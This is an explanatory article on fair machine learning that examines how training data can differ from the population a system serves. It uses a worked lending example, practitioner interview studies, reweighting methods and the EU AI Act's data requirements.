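# Real-world populations and training data in fair machine learning

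## How training data can differ from the population a system serves

Fair machine learning studies how systems that learn from data affect different groups of people, and how to change those systems when some groups fare worse. Most of these systems classify or score people, for example by estimating whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a patient has a disease, or whether a defendant will commit another crime. A learning algorithm derives the rule behind each estimate from past cases, and the people in those cases often differ from the people the system will later score. Many developers respond by adding records, dropping them, or counting some more than others, but they disagree about what the altered data should look like.

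Each record describes a past case by its features, such as income or credit history, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Developers usually split their records into training data, from which the algorithm builds the model, and test data, which they hold back to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. A system's population of use is the people on whom it will be used, with their real proportions and outcomes. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that this population is not guaranteed to resemble the one that supplied the data. Training and test data usually come from the same file and share its faults, so a model can do well on its test data and badly in use.

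A group is a set of people who share a protected attribute such as sex, ethnicity or age band. Its base rate is the fraction of its members who have the positive label.

Suppose a lender uses a repaid loan as the positive label. (Some credit researchers use default instead, which swaps the meaning of every error rate.) The lender's population of use is 70% group A and 30% group B, and 50% of A and 20% of B would repay. Its file holds 1,000 past records: 900 from A, of whom 450 repaid, and 100 from B, of whom 20 repaid. The file has the right base rate for each group but too many records from A. As a result, 47% of the people in the file repaid, while only 41% of the population of use would. The algorithm also has only 20 examples of people from B who repaid, compared with 450 from A.

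### Kinds of mismatch

Training data can include groups in the wrong proportions, and this has caused problems in medicine. The Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, produced a widely used score for heart disease risk. Its original participants were nearly all white, and it began recruiting a more diverse group only in 1994. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the score was inaccurate for people who were not white. When researchers kept the same risk factors but recalculated their weights using data from diverse participants, the predictions became about equally good across racial groups. Image collections have the same problem. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, come from the United States, compared with 2.1% from India and 1% from China.

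Training data that matches the population's proportions can still contain too few examples of a small group. Suresh and Guttag note that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a perfectly representative sample will probably produce a less robust model for that group.

A file can have the right share of each group and still hold unrepresentative people from each one. A lender, for instance, learns whether someone repays only after making the loan, so its file ordinarily holds only accepted applicants, whom an earlier model rated least risky. If the 100 people from B in the example had passed such a filter, perhaps 40 of them would have repaid, and a new model would expect 40% repayment from a group in which 20% repay. Test data from accepted applicants then overstate how well the model works. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with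 data from a micro-lender that had approved some loans at random, which provided a rare sample of the true borrower population. In its experiments, guessing the missing outcomes of rejected applicants and adding them to the training data brought modest gains. Correcting the evaluation looked more promising. Using the corrected estimates to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

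The harm from such selection depends on what drove it. If the lender accepted people only on recorded features, a model of repayment given those features can still be right. If staff also turned people down over something outside the records, such as a court judgment, then accepted and rejected applicants with identical features will repay at different rates, and the lender can't detect this from the file. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams to analyze different kinds of selection. When entry into the data depends only on group, the best possible model that takes group as an input also holds for the full population. When entry depends on the outcome, the model's probabilities are wrong. By this analysis, the selection in the lender's file, which has correct base rates,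 is harmless, but the result assumes the best possible model, which the lender is unlikely to get with only 100 records from B.

It also matters how the groups differ from each other. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four simple patterns, which are easy to put in the lender's terms:

- Under covariate shift, people in B have different incomes from people in A, but at any given income the two groups repay at the same rate.
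- Under outcome shift, incomes are alike, but at the same income the groups repay at different rates because of something that the file does not record.
- Under label shift, base rates differ, but good borrowers have the same features in both groups, and so do bad ones.
- Under presentation shift, base rates are equal, but good or bad borrowers have different features in each group.

Under covariate shift, group shares hardly matter once there is enough data, because the same rule is correct for everyone. Under outcome shift, they matter a good deal if the model does not take group as an input. Suppose that at some income 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay. A model fitted to the lender's file will predict a 58% chance of repayment for everyone at that income. A model fitted to data with the population's group shares would predict 54%, and one fitted to equal numbers from each group would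 predict 50%. All three predictions are too low for A and too high for B, and the group shares in the data determine how large the error is for each group.

Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups, and collecting more data of the same kind does not correct it. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She adds pictures of women until there are as many as of men, and the detector improves. A colleague who predicts the suitability of job candidates from human assessors' ratings also adds more records of women, but his model does not improve, because the ratings are a poor measure of actual qualification and the new ones are no better than the old. Arrest records are a common real example. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest more people there, so the relationship between being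 arrested and having committed a crime differs by group. If the lender's staff had recorded half of B's good borrowers as defaulters, over late payments that they forgave in A, the file would show a base rate of 10% for B, and another thousand records labelled the same way would show about the same rate.

Past unfairness can also reach a model through accurate labels. It may be true that 20% of B repay, and the reason may be, for example, generations of worse pay. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and illustrate it with image search: women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and it is an open question whether 5% of the pictures for "CEO" should show women. A lender cannot find historical bias by comparing its file with the population, because the two agree on this point. It can find label bias, but only if it has a better record of the outcome to compare with.

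Finally, a population can change after the training data is collected, and a system can be used in a new place. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built prediction tasks from US census surveys, on subjects such as income, employment and health insurance, for every state and for five years. When they trained a model on one state and tested it on another, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall, with no pattern that would let a developer predict the change. Over time, somewhat to their surprise, the fairness measures changed less than accuracy. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) treat changes in groups' shares of the population as the main cause of problems after deployment, though states presumably differ in many other ways too. A system's own decisions can also change the population or the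 data later collected from it. A school that predicts which students will drop out may then help them stay, and a lender's next dataset will not show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### What "balanced" and "representative" mean

People who find a fault of this kind often say they want balanced data, which can mean at least four different requests. The table shows what the lender would have to do to meet each one if the dataset stayed at 1,000 records and changed no more than necessary.

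| Dataset | Records from A (good) | Records from B (good) | Good records in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file as it stands | 900 (450) | 100 (20) | 470 |
| Population shares | 700 (350) | 300 (60) | 410 |
| Equal group sizes | 500 (250) | 500 (100) | 350 |
| Equal label counts | 904 (479) | 96 (21) | 500 |
| Equal base rates across groups | 900 (423) | 100 (47) | 470 |

Data are representative, in a narrow sense, when their group shares match those of the population the system serves. They are group-balanced when the groups are of equal size, and label-balanced when there are as many good records as bad ones. Label balance slightly reduces B's share here, because the lender has to remove some bad records and B is overrepresented among them. Population shares and equal group sizes both require more people from B than the file contains, so the lender must find new records, repeat old ones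 or give them extra weight. Equal base rates require 47 good records from B, but the lender has seen only 20, and the resulting dataset describes B inaccurately.

A developer could satisfy three of the requests at once with 250 records in each of the four combinations of group and label. The dataset would have groups of equal size, equal numbers of each label and equal base rates, but it would match the population the system serves only in group A's base rate.

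"Representative" is no more precise in ordinary use. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the dispute over its meaning to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed replacing full counts with samples that would form an "approximate miniature" of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the idea to the sampling method instead of the sample itself. If the statistician knows each person's chance of selection, a lopsided sample can still give accurate estimates after weighting, and people now speak of samples "weighted to be representative". The lender's file fails Kiaer's standard but might meet Neyman's if the lender knew how likely each applicant had been to enter it.

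Machine-learning researchers often call data representative when it includes every relevant part of the population, in whatever proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, call this coverage and distinguish it from reflection, where the sample copies the population's proportions. They reviewed 140 papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021 and found coverage in 93 and reflection in 25 (a paper could use both). The lender's file arguably has coverage, since it includes B.

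Borza and colleagues offer a formal measure of representativeness in the sense of reflection. It is the distance between the average group membership in the dataset and in the target population, so a smaller distance means a more representative dataset. For the share of B, the lender's distance is 0.30 minus 0.10, or 0.20. The measure is easy to compute but narrow, since a dataset with the right group shares would score zero even if every label were wrong.

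### How to measure fairness

Researchers judge a trained model with measures that compare groups, and each measure compares something different. Suppose the lender's model approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

Demographic parity means that the model approves the same share of each group. This model doesn't satisfy it, because it approves 50% of A and 32% of B. Equal true and false positive rates mean that good borrowers have the same chance of approval in every group, and so do bad borrowers. This model meets that condition, approving 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad borrowers in each group. Equal accuracy means that the model is right equally often in each group, and this model is right 80% of the time in both. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies in each group, so that among people with a predicted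 60% chance of repaying, 60% do repay in both A and B.

Calibration applies to probabilities. A similar measure for yes-or-no decisions is the share of approved people who repay, which for this model is 80% in A and 50% in B. No better design would remove that gap while keeping the error rates equal. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove in the textbook chapter *Classification* that when base rates differ, a classifier that ever approves a bad borrower cannot equalise both error rates and also make its approvals and refusals equally reliable in every group. Demographic parity also conflicts with unequal base rates, because a model that made no mistakes would approve 50% of A and 20% of B.

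Base rates can also make accuracy misleading. A lender that refused everyone would be right about 50% of A and 80% of B, so it would appear to favour B. A similar problem affects UCI Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US survey that hundreds of fairness papers have used. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues found that a standard model was right for 85% of people overall, but for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Few people in either group earned that much at the time, so a guess of "no" was nearly always correct. Pfohl and colleagues conclude more generally that equal performance doesn't reliably indicate fairness, even when the data are representative, because the best model for each group will usually perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ.

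If only the group shares change, a fixed model keeps the same approval and error rates within each group, but its overall rates can change. Taturyan and colleagues show that the overall approval rate changes linearly with a group's share, with a slope equal to the demographic parity gap. The overall approval rate therefore stays the same under every mix only if the model satisfies demographic parity. The lender would estimate an approval rate of 48.2% from its file, where B's share is 10%, but the rate will be 44.6% in the population of use, where B's share is 30%.

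### Four views of what the data should be

Developers who agree that the lender's file is faulty can still disagree about the remedy. Some think training data should match the population the system serves, with 30% of the records from B. Others think small groups should make up a larger share of the data than of the population, so that the algorithm has enough cases to learn from. Others want to correct the data for past unfairness, so that the model does not reproduce it. And some would keep the mix of data and change something else, such as the features, the learning method or the threshold for approval.

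## What practitioners report about the mismatch, and how they respond

Many people who build machine-learning systems know that their training data differ from the population their systems are used on, and the remedy they name most often is changing the data. This evidence comes from interviews and surveys, most of them small.

*Navigating Fairness* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) reports on 22 interviews planned between July and October 2023. Thirteen participants lived in Australia, three in Nepal and one each in six other countries. The researchers recruited only people who had technical jobs, such as machine-learning engineer or data scientist, and had met a fairness problem at work. Each interview lasted 40 to 45 minutes and consisted of open questions, for example about the challenges of developing a fair system.

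The researchers analyzed the answers using socio-technical grounded theory, a method that draws its categories from the answers themselves. They gave each relevant remark a short code, merged codes with nearly the same meaning, and grouped the results into broader categories. For instance, they merged "access to limited data" and "lack of data access" into the concept "gaining access to datasets", which they put in a category of problems with the development process. They built this scheme from 13 interviews, then held nine more and coded those to fit it. The first author did most of the coding, and the others commented. The resulting numbers are counts of people who mentioned a subject, so if seven people named a problem, the other 15 may also have had it without mentioning it.

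### The usual remedy changes the data again

Seven participants said they found it hard to balance their training data against the data a system receives after release. Six of them were among the 17 who said they balance their datasets by augmentation, a term participants used broadly for repeating records, generating synthetic ones and altering existing ones. One participant stretched and compressed audio recordings where there were too few.

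Developers augment a dataset because it does not resemble the population, but the augmented dataset may not resemble the population either. P10, an engineer in Australia, said of oversampling and generated data that "we cannot ensure the data distribution of augmented data is identical" to that of the real world. In P10's view, a team can only assume that the two are close.

If the lender repeats records from group B until the groups are equal in size, the share of people in the file who repaid falls from 47% to 35%. The true share is 41%, so the file now understates repayment by as much as it overstated it before. If the lender stops when B reaches 30% of the file, the group shares are right, but the record of each of the 100 people from B appears almost four times. The file still has only 20 different people from B who repaid, and anything peculiar about those 20 now has almost four times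 the influence on the model.

Synthetic records can introduce a problem that repeated records do not. P15, an engineer in Japan, described a project on photos of people in which the team had to augment its data. The synthetic photos did not match real ones, and the model learned to tell the two apart, which P15 called "kind of an eye opener". This could hurt a particular group, such as very heavy people, who P15 said are hard to find for such projects. If most pictures of them were synthetic, traces of the image generator would predict heaviness in the training data, and a model could do well by detecting those traces. It would then have learned little about heavy people that it could apply in use, where every photo is real. Experiments would be needed to measure how often this happens and how much it reduces accuracy.

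Pant and colleagues say that previous studies had not reported the difficulty of balancing real-world data against training data. This may be true of interview studies, but only in the sense that none had treated the difficulty as a separate category. The mismatch was already well known. Suresh and Guttag had described its main forms five years earlier, and practitioners had told other interviewers about many of the problems it causes.

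### Who can collect better data

A team that can collect data from more people in a small group does not have to duplicate the records it already has. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, studied how often teams are in that position. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were. Many interviewees looked first to the training data for a fix, while academic researchers at the time mostly took the data as given and tried to correct the algorithm. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. Of those respondents, 73% (about 41 people) said their teams had collected more training data, the most common approach.

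Holstein and colleagues report that 65% of respondents had some control over data collection and curation, but later put control over collection processes at 25%, so it is unclear how many teams control what they collect. Perhaps the larger figure includes people who can only choose among records that others gathered. Of the 65%, a little over half said they considered fairness during collection and curation. Most interviewees had no process for assembling balanced or representative data, and one data scientist summed up the team's policy as "If it is available to us, we ingest it."

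Teams with control over their data still had to know what to look for. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were very rare in the data, and could not see how to find more without paying people to score every essay. The lender has the same problem with good borrowers from B, because another hundred people from the group would include only about 20. A developer of image-captioning software knew that the system misidentified celebrities from some countries, but nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like, so they could not add the right pictures.

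One captioning team in the interviews started by collecting data whenever it found a fairness problem, while another treated data collection as a last resort because of the expense. Teams also didn't know how much data would be enough. A product manager described the method as "hope and trial and error", and a developer on the same team said that the first estimate was often wrong, which was a problem when each answer took two weeks. Two thirds of survey respondents said that help with such estimates would be at least very useful. One engineer also wondered whether it was right to seek people out for their personal characteristics, even to make a product work better for them.

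Data on some groups are scarce even when a team is willing to collect them. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*. One had found plenty of pictures from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from African and Middle Eastern countries. Another said collecting data in remote regions might mean handing out smartphones first. A third doubted that synthetic data would solve the problem, because "it's still the same underlying data distribution".

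The curators also described unplanned changes in the composition of their datasets. For example, filters meant to remove low-quality text can also remove African American and Hispanic American vernacular, which reduces the share of text by those groups. Datasets that consist of links to web pages lose records as the links break, so a dataset that was balanced on release may become unbalanced.

### How practitioners rate balancing, and what they mean by it

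Rebalancing existing records avoids most of these difficulties, which may be why it is popular. In *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues asked 155 practitioners to rate 28 fairness practices from the research literature on how often people apply them, how much they improve fairness and how much effort they take. Each practice came with a short description and an example about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The example for data balancing was to oversample Black people until the dataset was balanced by skin colour.

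The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group practices with similar ratings:

| Practice | Frequency of use | Effect on fairness | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the data | Highest of three groups | Lowest of three groups (average to high) | No agreement |
| Searching the data for discrimination | Highest of three groups | High | Average to high |
| Selecting diverse data to represent sensitive groups | No agreement | Average to very high | No agreement |

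Respondents considered data balancing one of the four most common practices, but they expected less from it than from many others, although no practice received mainly low ratings for its effect. Voria and colleagues suspect that practitioners favour practices that already fit their usual work, without much regard for how far they reduce bias. That would fit the interviews, in which people described augmentation as a routine step.

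However, the ratings are impressions, and nobody measured an effect. The researchers divided the list among three questionnaires, so only 47 to 56 people rated each practice. Respondents could answer that they had no idea, and did so about 5% of the time or less. The researchers take this as a sign that respondents knew the practices. But the figure seems low for a list that includes some quite specialised methods, and some people may have just rated the description they had read.

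The survey also grouped repeating, dropping, filtering and relabeling records together as data balancing. A lender that repeats the records of good borrowers from B and a lender that relabels bad borrowers as good would both have ticked the same box, though the second has changed what is recorded about individual borrowers.

Practitioners use the word just as loosely. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, published 26 interviews that December, about projects in 23 countries. Asked for an example of a fairness concern, half of the participants described a problem with the quality, balance or representation of data. These problems were of different kinds:

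- An engineer in Ecuador had a dataset from the United States that did not match Black people in Ecuador, and the model kept failing to recognise people with dark skin. The team ended up creating and labelling its own data.
- A data scientist, also in Ecuador, had many customers with high incomes and few with low ones, and thought that the numbers at each level should be equal. The same person had too few examples of customers with incomes above 10 million to model them, and treated them as outliers.
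- A health researcher in Vietnam had more patients than healthy people.

In the terms of the lender's example, the engineer wanted representative data, the data scientist wanted group-balanced data, and the health researcher wanted label-balanced data. A team may also respond to a very small group by leaving it out, as the data scientist did with the richest customers.

Practitioners plainly favour changing the data, but the surveys don't show where they stand in the dispute over what training data should look like, or whether they have chosen a target at all. Seventeen of Pant and colleagues' participants balance their datasets, but the researchers did not count how many aim for the population's shares and how many for equal groups. Voria and colleagues, whose respondents said balancing is common, did not count this either.

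### Why many teams cannot measure the mismatch

The lender knows B's share of its file only because it recorded everyone's group. Many teams don't record this, so they cannot tell whether a group is underrepresented or how the model treats it.

Most methods for auditing a model's fairness require knowing each person's demographic group, but many of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees could get such information only for whole regions or organisations, or not at all. For instance, school policies and a federal law on student records usually prevent companies that make software for American schools from collecting pupils' demographic details. A few teams tried to work with coarser figures but soon gave up for lack of time. One interviewee explained that even good figures for a school can mislead, because the product may be used only in classes for gifted pupils or only in remedial classes.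 Of the survey respondents who answered a question on this, 70% said that tools for auditing without individual demographics would be at least very useful.

Some teams guess people's demographics from other data. A data scientist who worked on automated hiring told Holstein and colleagues about a tool that estimated sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses. The team found it unreliable and decided not to use it. Interviewees worried that such a tool would have its own biases and would need auditing too.

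Even a fairly accurate guess can distort the picture when one group is small. Suppose the lender guesses each borrower's group and is right 90% of the time for both. It will correctly place 90 of its 100 people from B, but it will also place 90 of its 900 people from A in B. The lender will then believe that B makes up 18% of the file when the true share is 10%. Half of the people it counts as B really belong to A, so it will estimate that 35% of B repaid, when only 20% did. The apparent gap in repayment between the groups shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 15. (This assumes that the wrong guesses have nothing to do with repayment. If they do, the result could be better or worse.)

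In other cases the information exists but the developers may not see it. Four of Pant and colleagues' participants had trouble accessing the data they needed, and one blamed confidentiality rules. Another participant depended on other teams to collect the data and said, "we don't know what they actually provide to us". A software engineer in finance told Boufaied and colleagues that the developers could see only about 40% of a bank's data.

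One way to detect label bias is to check whether annotators of different backgrounds label the same records differently, but this requires information about the annotators. Zhao and colleagues found that the companies that supply annotators may withhold this information, and that asking about certain attributes may be illegal in some countries.

Ten participants in Pant and colleagues' study said they look for bias by running the model on test data, and one described splitting a single dataset into training, validation and test portions. This can reveal that a model does worse for one group if the data identify the group and include enough of its members, but not faults that the test data share with the rest of the dataset. If the lender sets aside 200 records at random, about 20 will come from B and about four of those will have repaid, too few to show much about how the model treats good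 borrowers from B. One participant wished for a tool to detect biased data automatically. IBM and others had already published fairness toolkits, but a toolkit cannot compare groups that the data do not identify.

Teams often learn of the mismatch from their models' results. In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents said it was at least very accurate that their teams found serious problems only after release, despite having run user studies. A software engineer said of an image classifier that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiences among 22 professionals on four projects, who often noticed bias when a model's output did not match reality. One team saw that it needed more varied data when its model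 recognised actions only if white people performed them. Another participant had tried to prevent bias by balancing the data, "but in reality, we don't always have balanced data".

### How much weight small samples can bear

Interviews are a good way to show that a problem exists and how it arises. P15's story is a single case, but it is enough to establish that a model can learn to spot synthetic photos. Separate groups of researchers, who recruited in different years and in different ways, kept hearing about missing and lopsided data, so the complaint is unlikely to be limited to one company or country.

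Even so, 26 interviews may be too few to identify all the problems. Boufaied and colleagues tracked when new participants stopped raising new themes. They never reached that point for the challenges of applying fairness, because the last participant mentioned AI-generated images, a challenge nobody else had raised. The team had not known about these images at the start.

The interviews are weak evidence of how common any problem is. Pant and colleagues did not choose their 22 participants at random, and even if they had, seven participants mentioning a problem would be compatible with a true share of practitioners anywhere from about 14% to 55%. Three people responded to their first appeal on social media, and the other 19 came forward after the researchers offered a gift card worth 50 Australian dollars. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had attracted bad press and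 asked contacts to pass the invitation on. Many of those contacts declined for fear that their company's name would leak.

Both samples probably contain people who think about fairness more than their colleagues do. Boufaied and colleagues left the word "fairness" out of their invitations for this reason. One of their participants said at first that he had never heard of fairness in this sense, and another thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. But five of Pant and colleagues' participants, all of whom had dealt with fairness problems at work, also described a fair system as an accurate one. This confusion may well be more common among practitioners who have not dealt with such problems.

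A larger sample reduces random error but does not remove selection bias. Voria and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and discarded 91 of 246 responses, mostly from people with no experience of machine learning. About two thirds of the remaining respondents were 30 or younger, and three quarters were in Europe. Holstein and colleagues ran the largest survey, but they did so before 2020 and recruited respondents through personal contacts and online forums.

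All of these studies also rely on what people say they do. None of the researchers inspected the participants' datasets or tested their models before and after a change. So although 17 out of 22 people said they balance their data, this is not evidence that the data came to resemble the population the model is used on, or that any group was better off.

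## The case for training data that match the population

The simplest proposal is that training data should match the population the system will serve. For the lender, this means taking 30% of the records from group B. Survey statisticians have worked with this idea for more than a century, and European law now contains a version of it.

### Reasons to match the population

A model's average error in use is the average of its error rates for each group, weighted by each group's share of the population. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of A and 30% of B. If the population where it is used is 70% A and 30% B, it will be wrong for 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%, or 16% of people. In the lender's file, where B's share is only 10%, it is wrong for 12%. Testing the model on records drawn at random from the population would give the lender an unbiased estimate of the true figure, which may be too high or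 too low in any one sample but is right on average.

The mix of groups matters for training too, because most learning algorithms minimize average error on the training data. If the data have equal numbers from each group, then relative to the groups' sizes in the population, a mistake about a person from B counts 2.3 times as much as a mistake about a person from A. A developer may want that, but needs a reason for it. Proportional data give every future applicant equal weight, which is probably the best argument for matching the population.

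When training data match the population, predicted probabilities also match the repayment rate of applicants as a whole. In the earlier example of a model that ignores group, the 54% prediction from population shares is wrong for A and for B, but 54% of all applicants at that income will repay. A lender that set interest rates using the 50% prediction, which comes from training data with equal numbers from each group, would overestimate its losses.

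Another argument is that matching the population makes training data more legitimate, because nobody's case counts for more just because a developer preferred it. Chasalow and Levy recount that early statisticians spoke of "fair samples" when everyone had about the same chance of selection, and that the pollster George Gallup presented his polls in the 1930s and 40s as miniature electorates that gave ordinary people a voice. Matching also lets outsiders check the data's proportions against a census or a log of applications, whereas a developer free to choose any mix could choose the one that makes the results look best.

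### How to make the data match

If the lender can collect new records, it can use stratified sampling, which means picking a set number of applicants at random from each group, here 700 from A and 300 from B. To get their labels, it would have to lend to all of them. A simple random sample of 1,000 would usually contain between about 270 and 330 people from B. Stratification removes that variation, which matters to anyone who has only one sample and may be the "victim of a poor draw", as one statistician put it in 1939.

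Post-stratification works on data the lender already has. The lender sorts the records into groups, calculates the repayment rate in each, and averages the rates, weighting each by the group's share of the population. The result is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%, which is the true rate. The raw file gives 47%. The lender needs a reliable source for the population shares, such as a log of everyone who applied.

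Importance weighting applies the same correction to individual records, so that a learning algorithm can use it:

1. The lender finds each group's share of the population of use and its share of the data.
2. It divides the first by the second to get the group's weight. For A this is 0.70 / 0.90, or 0.78, and for B it is 0.30 / 0.10, or 3.
3. It multiplies the model's error on each record by the weight of that person's group.
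4. It trains the model to make the weighted total as small as possible.

The 900 records from A now count as 700, and the 100 from B count as 300. Each record from B therefore has almost four times the influence of one from A, the same ratio as when the lender repeats B's records until they make up 30% of the file.

Developers can base weights on any recorded feature, but each added feature leaves fewer records in each group. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so a file of 1,000 records has an average of about 17 for each. Some combinations will probably have no records, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. Chasalow and Levy describe a "universal representativeness ideal", in which a sample matches the population on every variable at once, and explain that it is impossible, so somebody has to choose which variables to match.

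Group weights also assume that the people from B in the file resemble the people from B in the population. If an earlier filter had left a file in which 40% of B repaid, the weighted repayment rate would be 47% instead of 41%, and the lender would see no sign of a problem. Weighting does not correct wrong labels. If the model takes group as an input and has plenty of data on both groups, weighting by group changes little, because the model can learn a separate rule for each.

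### What weighting costs

Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few records carry much of the total. Effective sample size expresses the loss as the number of equally weighted records that would be as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The formula comes from comparing the variance of a weighted average with that of a plain one. If each record has the same variance, a plain average of n records has that variance divided by n. A weighted average has that variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights and divided by the square of the sum of the weights. The effective sample size is the n that makes the variances of the two averages equal.

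In the lender's file, the weights add up to 1,000. The squared weights add up to about 544 for A and 900 for B, or 1,444 in all. Dividing the square of 1,000 by 1,444 gives about 692, so the 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 692 unweighted ones.

This rule of thumb slightly overstates the loss here, because repayment varies less in B, where 20% repay, than in A, where half do. The weighted file estimates the overall repayment rate about as precisely as 800 records collected in the right proportions would.

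The lender should accept this loss if it wants to estimate the overall rate. Weighting raises the standard error, the typical size of the random error, from about 1.6 to 1.7 percentage points, but it removes a systematic error of 6 points. The trade-off gets worse as the number of people from B in the file falls. With only 10, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would drop to about 105.

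An overall figure of 692 also gives no information about B. The lender still has data on 100 people from B, of whom 20 repaid, so its estimate of B's repayment rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points with or without the weights. Yet the weighted file's distance from the population would be zero on Borza and colleagues' measure of representativeness.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind systems it classes as high-risk. Under the wording in force since 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups on whom the provider (roughly,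 the developer) intends to use the system. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as that purpose requires. A recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the same standard of representativeness to the labels.

A provider can meet these standards by combining datasets, so the lender could pair its file with another that has more people from B. Providers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data.

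Article 10 does not define "sufficiently representative" or mention proportions. Its reference to the setting of use suggests that data should resemble the people there, but the word "sufficiently" and the mention of groups could equally mean that each group needs enough records. Some commentary tends toward the second reading. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) interprets the Act as widening completeness from missing values in a record to the coverage of populations. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), includes representativeness in assessing whether data are available, sufficient in quantity and adequate.

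*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Article into questions for companies that use language models to assess job applicants. One is whether the test data are diverse enough across protected characteristics to detect differences in performance, and another is whether the data reflect realistic applicant pools. A dataset with 500 people from each of the lender's groups would do well on the first question and badly on the second. A proportional dataset might do the reverse if one group were very small. A further question is how companies measured representativeness statistically, which leaves the choice of measure to them.

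No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product law. Annex III includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, so lenders in the EU have until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the changes.

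The same amendment changed the rules on sensitive data, which matter here because a lender that does not know who belongs to B cannot calculate a weight for B. EU data protection law restricts the use of what it calls special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity and health (sex and age are not among them). The AI Act made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, and the amendment moved this from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process such data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. They must also:

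- limit re-use of the data and protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why they needed the data.

The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers, on the same conditions, organisations that use those systems and providers and users of other AI systems and models, though it does not require them to look for bias. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare for the later deadlines. The lender can therefore use ethnicity data now, if it meets the conditions, to check whether its model treats B worse. The deletion rule may cause trouble later, because if the lender's applicants change, it will need to know their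 groups again for the next check.

### Standards for representativeness and balance

Standards bodies have tried to make balance and representativeness measurable. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) lists them as separate characteristics of data. European standards bodies adopted the finished standard as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

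*From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) describes balance as the distribution of entities or their attributes within a dataset, so a developer can calculate it from the dataset alone. To assess representativeness, the developer also needs figures for a population. In the lender's file, the developer can count nine records from A for every one from B, but must know that 30% of applicants come from B to tell that the file is unrepresentative. The ISO/IEC draft defines the target population as the one a project team wants to draw conclusions about, which leaves the choice to the team.

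Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) say in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that organisations hardly use the ISO measures because the standards do not explain how to compute them. For example, one measure is the share of values that are "syntactically accurate", but the standard gives no way to decide which values are. Jung and colleagues wrote software for 20 of the measures, covering accuracy, completeness, consistency, currentness and timeliness, but not balance or representativeness.

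One measure they discuss comes close to what the lender needs. It compares the distribution of values in a column with a reference distribution. The lender could apply it to the column that records each person's group, with 70% A and 30% B as the reference. But the lender would have to supply those percentages, and if they came from the wrong population, the software would still return a score.

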